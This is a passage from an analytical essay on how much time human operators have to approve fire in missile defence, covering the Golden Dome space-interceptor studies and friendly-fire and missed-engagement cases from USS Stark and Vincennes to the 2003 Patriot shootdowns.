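At the study's prices, an interceptor in orbit costs roughly $20 million to $32 million, so the extra 2,000 needed to allow 30 seconds against a single Hwasong-18 would cost roughly $40 billion to $65 billion. Lamb and colleagues accept that cheaper rockets could cut this cost by a factor of ten or more. They also left out unreliable interceptors and enemy countermeasures, which would push the numbers up.

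Decision time also shortens the reach of interceptors on ships or drones. Thirty seconds reduces the reach of a 5 km/s interceptor against the Hwasong-18 by about 135 km, or 4.5 km for each second. That loss eliminates every area of sea from which the interceptor could protect even the American West Coast against launches from the sites the study considered.

The earlier study reached much the same view. Barton, Falcone and colleagues (2004), in *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, concluded that in most situations the defender would have to fire within a few seconds of confirming the launch of a large rocket, so the decision would be "almost automatic". The defender would also have too little time to fire again after a miss. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), who co-wrote the report, summarised it for other physicists in *Boost-Phase Defense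 Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*. They estimated that about 1,600 satellites would be needed to defend against one solid-fuelled missile with no decision time, the same figure as in the 2025 study. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Frederick Lamb co-chaired the first study and chaired the second, which used the same method.

Saturation works here as it does at sea. Stopping ten missiles launched together takes ten times as many interceptors as stopping one. But the satellites' motion refills the gaps in about 200 seconds, so if the launches are spaced farther apart than that, the defense needs no more interceptors than it would for a single launch.

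General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, has said that the system can be entirely human-in-the-loop in peacetime and move towards automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant object that nobody has settled who decides that the threat has accelerated. The orbital figures also suggest that if the government buys 1,600 interceptors because that is enough for automatic fire, switching to human approval will leave gaps in the coverage. A surprise attack would come while the system was in peacetime mode, when those gaps were present. The number of interceptors the government puts in orbit largely determines how long a person has to decide.

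### Does a human fit into 90 seconds?

Michael's scenario can be checked against these timelines. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that a space-based interceptor could hopefully hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch.

If an interceptor must reach the missile within 90 seconds of launch and the system can fire after 45 seconds, as in the solid-fuel case, the interceptor has 45 seconds to fly. It spends nearly all of that time accelerating and covers about 100 km. A 30-second human decision would leave it 15 seconds, enough to cover about 11 km. Michael is right that there is no time for a human decision. But by the inverse-square rule, even a fully automatic system would need more than 25,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile. Barton and colleagues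 thought it practically impossible for any interceptor rocket to reach a missile with a boost phase of two minutes or less.

On a more favourable reading, Michael's statement that "we have 90 seconds to act", quoted in Pirate Wires (2026), could refer to the time left once the system knows where to aim. The solid-fuelled missile in the 2025 study leaves 120 seconds at that point, so a 30-second decision and a 90-second flight would just fit, but the defence would need more than twice as many interceptors. Neither study modelled Michael's actual target, and Lamb and colleagues left out hypersonic gliders and the Chinese arsenal, which they expected to be harder to stop.

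Approval could come from the ground, so it would not require stationing people in space to see, target and shoot, which Michael also told Pirate Wires is impractical. The American Physical Society studies in effect allow for approval from the ground, because their "decision time" includes communication between parts of the system. It also includes estimating what kind of missile is flying, resolving doubts about the defence's own performance, and other operational delays. A person would therefore have less than the full 30 seconds to think, and a headquarters that had to pass a request up the chain might spend all 30 communicating.

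Automation would not necessarily save those seconds either. In a 2026 conference talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb said that a system would usually need 30 seconds or more after the earliest possible firing time to determine whether a rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack trajectory. A computer that waits for that evidence loses as much reach as a person who does. It saves the time only by firing on weaker evidence, and Lamb warned that such short decision times raise the risk of firing by mistake. By contrast, Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reports that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues from the timelines that machines must run the system without human input. Both can be right, since there may be too little time for a human check and also too little for a machine to make a sound decision.

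Striking early avoids the light decoys that warheads hide among in space, but an attacker can also use countermeasures during the boost phase. Lamb and colleagues list decoy rockets launched alongside the missile, rocket-propelled decoys and jammers released by its upper stages, and warheads released while the last stage is still burning. They say North Korea could probably manage these, so China presumably could too. Michael told Pirate Wires that the system might use AI to tell decoys from missile bodies.

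This makes the choice harder than he claimed, but it doesn't obviously favour the human. An operator looking at the same infrared track would be no better at picking out the decoy. The machine must also tell an attack from a satellite launch. According to Barton and colleagues, the two can look so similar that the defence would often have to shoot at any rocket that nobody had confirmed as harmless beforehand. A person could confirm that much better an hour before the launch, by checking a notice from the country concerned, than in the 30 seconds after it.

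A correct shot carries some risk too. Hitting the booster usually leaves the warhead intact, which then falls short of its target. Lamb and colleagues say the warhead of a North Korean missile aimed at the United States could come down and explode in China, Russia, Canada or a nearer part of the United States. Avoiding friendly territory would sometimes require a hit within a 5-to-10-second window, and Barton and colleagues doubted that any system could do this reliably. A human approval step would make that window even harder to hit.

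### Three attacks that nobody stopped

If human delay causes missed engagements, the record of attacks that got through should include examples. Three well-known cases are unclear evidence of this, because in each the defender may also have failed to detect the weapon, or had its defences off before there was anything to decide.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran and on good terms with Washington, and the attack was a mistake. Stark "never fired a weapon nor employed a countermeasure", according to the released copy of the U.S. Navy's investigation (2018). A U.S. Naval Institute account gives this sequence.

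| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Stark's captain knows of the Iraqi aircraft, about 200 nautical miles away |
| 20:58 | Stark's own radar picks it up at 70 miles |
| 21:02 | The aircraft's radar locks on to the ship for several seconds |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send a standard warning, and the officer in charge replies "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles, and the watch misses the turn |
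| 21:07 | The aircraft fires its first missile from 22.5 miles |
| 21:08 | Stark sends radio warnings, arms its decoy launchers and puts Phalanx on standby |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The first hit came four minutes after the turn and more than an hour after the first report of the aircraft. The crew was slow to respond, though not because it was weighing whether to approve a shot that a machine had proposed. The tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence, did not believe the aircraft would attack, and the investigation found that the ship was also unprepared. The post for controlling the weapons was vacant when the attack began, and the technician who operated Phalanx and a fire-control radar had left on personal business. The second-in-command walked in about five minutes before the hit and did not ask what was going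 on.

The officer's disbelief had some basis. By the Naval Institute's count, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. In the earlier inequality, p was very low for an Iraqi aircraft approaching a US frigate, and shooting it down on sight would almost certainly have been a wrongful engagement. A radio call, a turn to bring the guns to bear and armed decoy launchers would have had almost no downside if the aircraft was harmless. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz, the crew had taken all these steps and also put a missile on the launcher. That Mirage never turned towards the ship, so the episode shows that a crew could get ready in time, but not that doing so would have stopped an attack.

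The Phalanx gun is the part of the Stark case that comes closest to the claim about human approval. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said the gun was normally kept in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He had accepted a higher risk of a missed engagement to lower the risk of a wrongful one. The ship's Standard missiles were useful only against the aircraft that launched the Exocets, so only Phalanx could have shot down the Exocets themselves, and it had to be in automatic to do so.

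Even then, Phalanx might not have worked. *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes officials as saying that Phalanx should have sounded an alarm in manual mode too, but it didn't. The missiles also came in near the edge of the gun's arc of coverage. A sensor that detects enemy radars may have missed them because its software was out of date, or its operator may have missed the signal because he had switched off an audible alarm that went off too often. *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Brindel later blamed the equipment. But the Navy's investigators found that the combat system had the "inherent capability" to defend the ship without taking the first hit, according to the newspaper's *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

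A lookout saw the missile coming and reported it, but the report did not reach the tactical action officer. The Stark attack is therefore much stronger evidence of the danger of slow, unready crews than of the danger of approval steps. A Phalanx in automatic mode would have removed the need for anyone to react in the last minute, but there is a fair chance it would have failed anyway.

The Israeli corvette INS Hanit is a clearer case of a defence left off. On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah hit it off Beirut with an anti-ship missile, killing four of its crew. The ship's anti-missile weapons were not active because the navy did not expect Hezbollah to have such a missile. The mistake was in the threat assessment, made hours or days earlier, and no operator hesitated over a target. A fully automatic system would also have failed if people had left it switched off. The hit does not show whether Hanit's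 sensors and weapons would have stopped the missile if they had been on.

On 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40 at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning and that nobody fired an interceptor. They class this as a failure of discrimination, meaning that the defenders detected the drone but did not tell it apart from their own. Early press reports also gave another explanation, that the drone flew too low for the radars to detect. If so, the defenders had no decision to make about it, and the case was a failure of detection.

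Delay is the least likely of the three explanations. Drones of this kind fly at around 50 m/s, so one that radar picks up at 10 km takes more than three minutes to arrive. If the crew did see it, they probably had time to shoot but no way to tell whose it was. An automatic system with the same information would have had to fire at both drones or at neither.

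## Identifying aircraft and missiles under pressure

At Tower 22, the defenders may have had minutes to shoot but no way to tell whose drone they were watching. By contrast, the computer aboard the American cruiser USS Vincennes held accurate data about an approaching aircraft on 3 July 1988, but the crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. They fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing on its usual route to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard.

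Vincennes carried the Aegis system, which recorded the radar's measurements and most operators' button presses. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared those tapes with the crew's testimony. The case is therefore unusually good evidence about how people misread their screens, because investigators of such accidents often know what people remember seeing but not what the screens showed.

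### Seven minutes aboard Vincennes

The ship had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Distances below are in nautical miles and times are in UTC.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
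| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain tells his superior he means to fire at 20 miles, and an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, reports of falling altitude begin |
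| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The aircraft climbed the whole way. The identification supervisor later remembered it at 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots, when the tapes show it at 12,000 feet and climbing at 380 knots. Another operator remembered it at 7,700 feet when it was 15 miles away, but it was actually at 11,000 feet.

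Some of these memories can't have influenced the decision to fire. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to a moment 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling through that height. But the captain, Will Rogers, testified that he had heard reports of a descent before he fired, and the officer who passed them to him confirmed it.

Rogers's superior had agreed that he could engage the aircraft at 20 miles if it ignored warnings, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. He could not wait much longer because his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles and he wanted room for a second shot. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

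The tapes also show people struggling with their equipment. The officer responsible for releasing the missiles pressed "engage" four times without first selecting a weapon, and another operator pressed the button for a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system accepted it.

### How an airliner became an F-14

Both civil and military aircraft respond on IFF Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 responded on Mode III with code 6760 throughout.

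The report of an F-14 came from a separate IFF panel, which displayed replies from a patch of sky that the operator had to move by hand. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left the panel aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. During that time the panel displayed a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, so the supervisor announced an F-14. Fogarty thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, whose signal reached the ship because the atmosphere was bending radio waves along the surface that day.

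The main Aegis computer attached each IFF reply to a particular track, and it never attached a Mode II reply to this one. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the air picture up to date, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but nobody withdrew the F-14 label. The second query removed the crew's best reason for thinking the aircraft was a fighter, though it didn't rule that out, since an Iranian fighter could also answer on Mode III or not reply.

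The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iraq had hit USS Stark the year before, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with the US Navy in April. The crew also had intelligence reports of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested that the coordinator had distorted data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario", and called this scenario fulfilment.

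The coordinator announced the aircraft's progress at every gap in the conversation and was eventually shouting. The senior air-defence officer, who advised Rogers directly, had the altitude on a console in front of him but did not check it. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He trusted his colleagues over the machine, so this was not automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence.

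Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the reported descent. The coordinator may have called out distances that others heard as altitudes, or he may have confused the two himself. The figures make this quite plausible, since the airliner was a little above 12,000 feet at 12 miles. Someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" as thousands of feet would have pictured an aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, the rate of descent the crew later reported.

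A third explanation is that the computer's track numbers caused confusion. Cox (2018), who directs the Navy's historical office, writes in *The Fog of War* that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original number, 4474. By then the airliner had become track 4131 and 4474 belonged to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman, so Rogers received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the recorded and remembered data statistically and also found support for Rogers's account of a second aircraft. She considered stress less important than Fogarty did. Her sources included interviews with Rogers, who stood to benefit from this explanation.

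Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because two aircraft never shared the number 4131. That doesn't rule out confusion over 4474, which was reassigned from one aircraft to another. His own timeline shows a Vincennes operator selecting track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is very close to the 445 or 450 knots that several of the crew remembered, and Flight 655 never flew that fast. But the system dropped track 4474 some 40 seconds later, apparently before the altitude reports went wrong. The mix-up may well explain the speed the crew remembered, but it explains the reported descent less well.

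### The displays, the gun battle and the captain's choices

In all three explanations, the equipment is partly to blame. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude. The smaller consoles showed it as a number, but not whether it was rising or falling. Near the end the airliner was gaining about 300 feet every ten seconds, so an operator who wanted the trend had to remember one five-digit number and compare it with a slightly larger one. Still, the senior air-defence officer would have needed only one glance at his console to see the trend. He had heard 11,000 feet at 15 miles, and the console would have shown about 12,000.

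Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens and separating crucial information from the rest. Fogarty wanted the IFF panel to follow the selected aircraft automatically. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Secretary of Defense also planned psychological tests for Aegis operators.

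As the gun battle continued, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment around the room where the crew was trying to identify the aircraft. Rogers considered the gunboats the more immediate danger and kept his own display on them. He later said he relied on his operators because they were better trained than he was at reading the consoles.

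He had also rearranged the team during the voyage to the Gulf. He put his best air-defence officer at his side, but that officer had to report on both the air and surface battles by radio. An officer with only on-the-job training for the role coordinated the ship's own air defence. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, concluded that this arrangement removed a check on what the operators were reporting. Fogarty thought it also caused the tactical information coordinator to take a leading role.

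Cox writes that Rogers had earlier moved the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, received an order to return, and then reversed course when Iranian boats fired near his helicopter. The chase took Vincennes into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Some other captains in the area thought Rogers had created his own emergency. If so, he had little time to identify the airliner partly because of his earlier decisions, though he still had to deal with an unidentified aircraft once the fighting had started.

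A written rule from the regional command also influenced the crew. It told them to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. Crist ordered a correction afterwards. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, and by Cox's account a sailor failed to find the flight when he checked the timetable in the dark control room and had to work out a time-zone difference. These faults in prior authorisation and preparation made the crew's expectation of an attack look like fact.

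Flight 655 did not answer the ship's warnings, and the crew took its silence as a sign of hostility. But most of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency, and none on the air traffic control channels the pilot was using. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the civil distress frequency. Even if he heard a warning there, he might not have known it was for him, because the wording did not clearly identify the aircraft.

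The reviewers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Crowe argued that Rogers would have treated an unidentified aircraft heading for his ship in much the same way as an F-14, and that the reports of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. Crist thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal. Fogarty, who ran the official investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source of tactical information. His view implies that the crew may have made the outcome worse by misreporting data that Aegis had right.

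Automating the Vincennes would not necessarily have made it safer. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which still required human judgement. One automatic rule in use that day labelled unknown aircraft as assumed enemies if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, and Flight 655 was far below both limits. But the Navy redacted some of the ship's other automatic rules, so outsiders can't tell whether the airliner would have been safe under them.

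The earlier inequality covers only tracks that the computer has flagged, so it doesn't apply to Vincennes, where the crew itself labeled the track hostile.

### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same airliner with less advanced equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, heard Vincennes call it an F-14 but judged that it was no threat. According to Fogarty, Carlson reasoned that the aircraft would not pass close to Sides, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, that nobody had detected any radar emissions from the aircraft, and that such an attack had no precedent. Cox adds that Carlson aimed his missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, and saw no reaction.

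Cox writes that Carlson thought the aircraft was an airliner. Fogarty's account differs slightly because two of the four reasons it gives for Carlson's judgment would also apply to a harmless F-14. Two of Carlson's crew concluded from the aircraft's IFF code that it was a civil flight. They said they told the officer in charge of the ship's tactical operations, but he did not remember hearing it.

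The Sides crew's judgment is good evidence that people could identify this aircraft correctly in the same few minutes, without needing better data than Vincennes had. But conditions were much easier for Sides, because it was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. If Carlson had been wrong about the threat, the harm would probably have fallen on Vincennes rather than his own ship.

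Carlson's assessment of Flight 655 was more accurate, but he did not pass it on because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture. Aboard Vincennes, an officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, but Rogers only raised a hand in reply, and the engagement continued.

### Flight 752 and the call that did not get through

Ukraine International Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. An Iranian air-defence unit expecting retaliation shot it down within minutes, killing all 176 people aboard.

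Iran's official investigation, completed in 2021, found that the crew had moved the missile unit and failed to realign it with north. This put its bearings off by 107 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran's main airport appeared to be approaching from the west-southwest. The operator tried to report the target, but his message never reached the coordination centre. The rules required him to hold fire unless the centre approved, but he fired within about a minute of detecting the aircraft. A Revolutionary Guard commander had earlier said that the operator mistook it for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

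Unlike the Vincennes crew, this operator was looking at false data, though only because people had set up the unit wrongly. A wrong bearing doesn't change the target's height or hide its climb, so he may still have had reason for doubt. A Canadian government forensic team concluded in 2021 that he had probably acted on his own. It found no sign of a deliberate plot, but blamed Iran's authorities for leaving the airspace open to airliners during an alert.

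The operator was supposed to get approval from a distant headquarters, but nothing in the launcher enforced this rule, so it depended on the self-restraint of someone who thought a missile was coming. A physical lock on firing without approval would have saved the airliner. With the link to headquarters down, it would also have stopped him from firing at a real cruise missile, and a commander who installed such a lock would have to accept that risk.

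### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter that was returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It fired at a second one and narrowly missed. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the accident entirely avoidable.

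The equipment was partly at fault. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had just changed and that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF was malfunctioning.

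That last detail probably matters most. The absence of a friendly reply is some evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but only when IFF works. When it is broken, friendly aircraft don't show up as friendly either, so a missing reply is almost no evidence. The new operators were reading the display as if IFF still worked.

The Washington Times reports that they had other evidence, "multiple data points" that should have shown them the aircraft were friendly. The carrier was conducting flight operations nearby, so returning jets were an obvious possibility. Seck writes that the captain had little grasp of the situation. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports that investigators concluded his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Fogarty,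 by contrast, had found that Rogers acted prudently.

The Navy's summary, reprinted by Seawaves, lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. The Navy uses this term for subordinates speaking up firmly and persistently when a superior is about to make a mistake. Vincennes had lacked it too. The summary also lists poor cohesion across the carrier's group and too little joint training. Task & Purpose reports that the group had fewer training opportunities than expected before it sailed, which made it harder for the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft to work together.

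The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* points to the strain that Red Sea deployments put on crews in ships' combat information centres. Strain may have made the error more likely, but it can't explain the IFF failure or why the incoming watch didn't know about it.

The Gettysburg crew clearly failed to catch an equipment fault, even though they had access to information that could have corrected the mistake. The case is weaker evidence that they made the outcome worse than an automatic system would have on its own. With the same broken IFF, an automatic system would also have detected unknown aircraft approaching the ship, and whether it fired would have depended on its rules.

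In a more recent case, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reported at the time that, according to US Central Command, Kuwaiti air defences had "mistakenly shot down" the jets and the cause was under investigation. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a press report that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, cites a congressional count that attributes the three losses to friendly fire. The count doesn't establish who misread what, so we can't yet draw reliable conclusions about human judgement from this case.

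### Gloucester, Jarrett and Petrov

Early on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Iraqi forces in Kuwait fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the American battleship USS Missouri. One fell into the sea. Michael Riley, an air-defence officer aboard the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw the other appear on his radar. American attack aircraft had been returning over the same stretch of coast at about the same speed, often with IFF switched off. Riley nevertheless felt almost at once that this was a missile, and Gloucester shot it down.

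The psychologist Gary Klein examined the case in his book *Sources of Power* (1998). Riley believed the contact had accelerated away from the coast, but the recordings showed no acceleration. According to Klein, the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so the radar could not pick it out from the clutter over land until it was farther out to sea. Riley had watched many returning aircraft and noticed a difference, although he was mistaken about what it was.

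Riley's case is uncomfortably close to that of the Vincennes, because in both an experienced man was sure he saw a movement that the recordings don't contain, and acted on it. But Riley also had a second radar measure the contact's height, which was lower than returning aircraft normally flew, and he still fired in time, although he had less than two minutes in all. The Vincennes officers had a little longer and had their aircraft's height in front of them, but the men advising Rogers did not check it.

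The same attack produced a machine error. Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar, to draw the missile away. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, a few miles off, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds struck Missouri. No one was killed. A person who knew that Missouri was launching decoys could probably have prevented this, if there had been time to consult them.

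Riley did better than Jarrett's Phalanx gun that morning, but their tasks were different. Riley, on Gloucester, was assessing a contact many miles away. Phalanx operates in the last few seconds before impact, when it has to react to almost anything that looks like an incoming missile. If a Silkworm had been heading for Jarrett, requiring human approval before the gun fired might have left the ship without its last defence.

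Stanislav Petrov, who reported the Soviet satellites' missile warning of 1983 as a malfunction, had no interceptor to fire. He also had several reasons for caution. He doubted that a real first strike would involve only five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he knew its weaknesses because he was an engineer who had worked on its procedures. Ground radars, which used a different kind of sensor, had not detected any missiles. This was weak evidence at first, since missiles so far away would still have been below the radars' horizon, but it became stronger with every minute.

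Petrov later said that he had never been certain. Like the Vincennes crew, he relied heavily on expectation, and he set aside an instrument reading because it didn't fit. His expectation happened to concern something he understood well, namely how a nuclear war would begin and how this particular system might fail. The Vincennes crew expected an attack because of general warnings about a holiday weekend and a code that intelligence had linked to F-14s.

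### What separated the catches from the errors

| Case | Independent information | What waiting seemed to risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Altitude on the consoles, which the captain's advisers did not check | The ship | 290 killed |
| Sides | No emissions, and no reaction to its guidance radar | Little for Sides itself | Held fire |
| Flight 752 | Headquarters, out of contact | The site he was defending | 176 killed |
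| Gettysburg | Evidence that the jets were friendly, not used | The ship | One jet lost |
| Gloucester | Height from a second radar | Missouri | Missile destroyed |
| Petrov | Ground radars and knowledge of the system | No chance of interception | False alarm stopped |

In all three cases where the mistake was caught, someone compared the first impression with information from elsewhere and gave that information weight. Such information was also available on Vincennes and Gettysburg. The difference was whether anyone looked at it and whether those who had doubts could make themselves heard. After the Vincennes investigation, Crowe suggested that a senior officer should confirm any report that changes the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire.

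Expertise helped people catch errors, but it didn't guarantee that they would. The senior air-defence officer on Vincennes had served aboard for five years, and Captain Rogers trusted him fully. That trust probably made things worse, because Rogers saw no reason to check what he said. Riley and Petrov had more specific knowledge. Riley knew how returning aircraft looked on that radar over that coast, and Petrov knew how his warning system could go wrong. Vincennes, by contrast, had arrived in the region only about six weeks before the shootdown and had never been in combat.

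The effect of time pressure is harder to separate from that of other factors. Riley had less time than Rogers and did better, so a few more seconds would not necessarily have saved Flight 655. Rogers was also fighting gunboats, and he might have used the same amount of time well if somebody else had been doing that.

The freedom to wait explains the Sides and Petrov cases well, because both men could withhold judgement without immediately losing a chance to defend themselves. It doesn't explain the Gloucester case, where waiting might have meant losing the battleship. Catching a mistake by holding fire is easier when delay carries little risk, but delay is dangerous in most of the engagements from which people want to remove the human.

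Six famous cases also cannot give an error rate, because wrongful engagements lead to long investigations, while a correct decision to leave an airliner alone is usually only logged. American ships in the Gulf monitored more than a thousand commercial flights a week in 1988, and their crews must have resolved many doubtful contacts without firing. Nobody knows how many of those contacts the computers would have got wrong. On 2 July, the cruiser USS Halsey warned off two Iranian aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz, and they turned away. That incident is probably remembered only because Vincennes shot down Flight 655 the next morning.

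## Human orders that conflict with an automatic system

Aboard the Vincennes, people misreported data that was correct in the computer, whereas in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the first error was the computer's. After one of those shootdowns, commanders added a human step, but it did not prevent the next. The Air Force then took the decision to fire away from the crews altogether.

### The Tornado

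At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, three days into the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a jet starting its descent could meet them.

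An IFF reply on Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew were unaware that it was not replying. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into this missile battery. Loading them might not have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes.

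The battery also had few other ways to notice the mistake. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

A person approved this shot. The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The difference matters because a crew could watch a track change over a minute but hardly over 10 seconds. The board's figure is probably more accurate,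 because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

Even with a minute to decide, the crew had a strong reason not to wait, since they thought the missile was heading for them. Their approval was required to fire, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

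### A second look

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, ready for ballistic missiles, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system engaged anything.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier from a mission over central Iraq. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Dallas television station, says the displays traced the reported missile to a launch point in Iraq and predicted that it would land on one of the batteries, Echo. Riggs had been embedded with Echo's battalion as a reporter but left before that night, so his account of the displays relies on unnamed Army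 sources.

The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the battalion's command centre, ordered the launchers brought to ready. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and their screens showed a track for an Iraqi missile that did not exist, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Two interceptors destroyed White's aircraft and killed him.

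Official and press accounts describe the order differently. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, which says the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that this violated proper procedures. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) paraphrases the same summary as saying the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If the Post is right, the director made a deliberate decision to fire and the ambiguity didn't matter. The quoted words fit Hawley's version better, though the Post's paraphrase suggests that "launch status" could be mistaken for an order to launch.

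### One order with two meanings

The standby step failed because the effect of "bring your launchers to ready" depended on a setting that the order did not mention.

| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready, missile track on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

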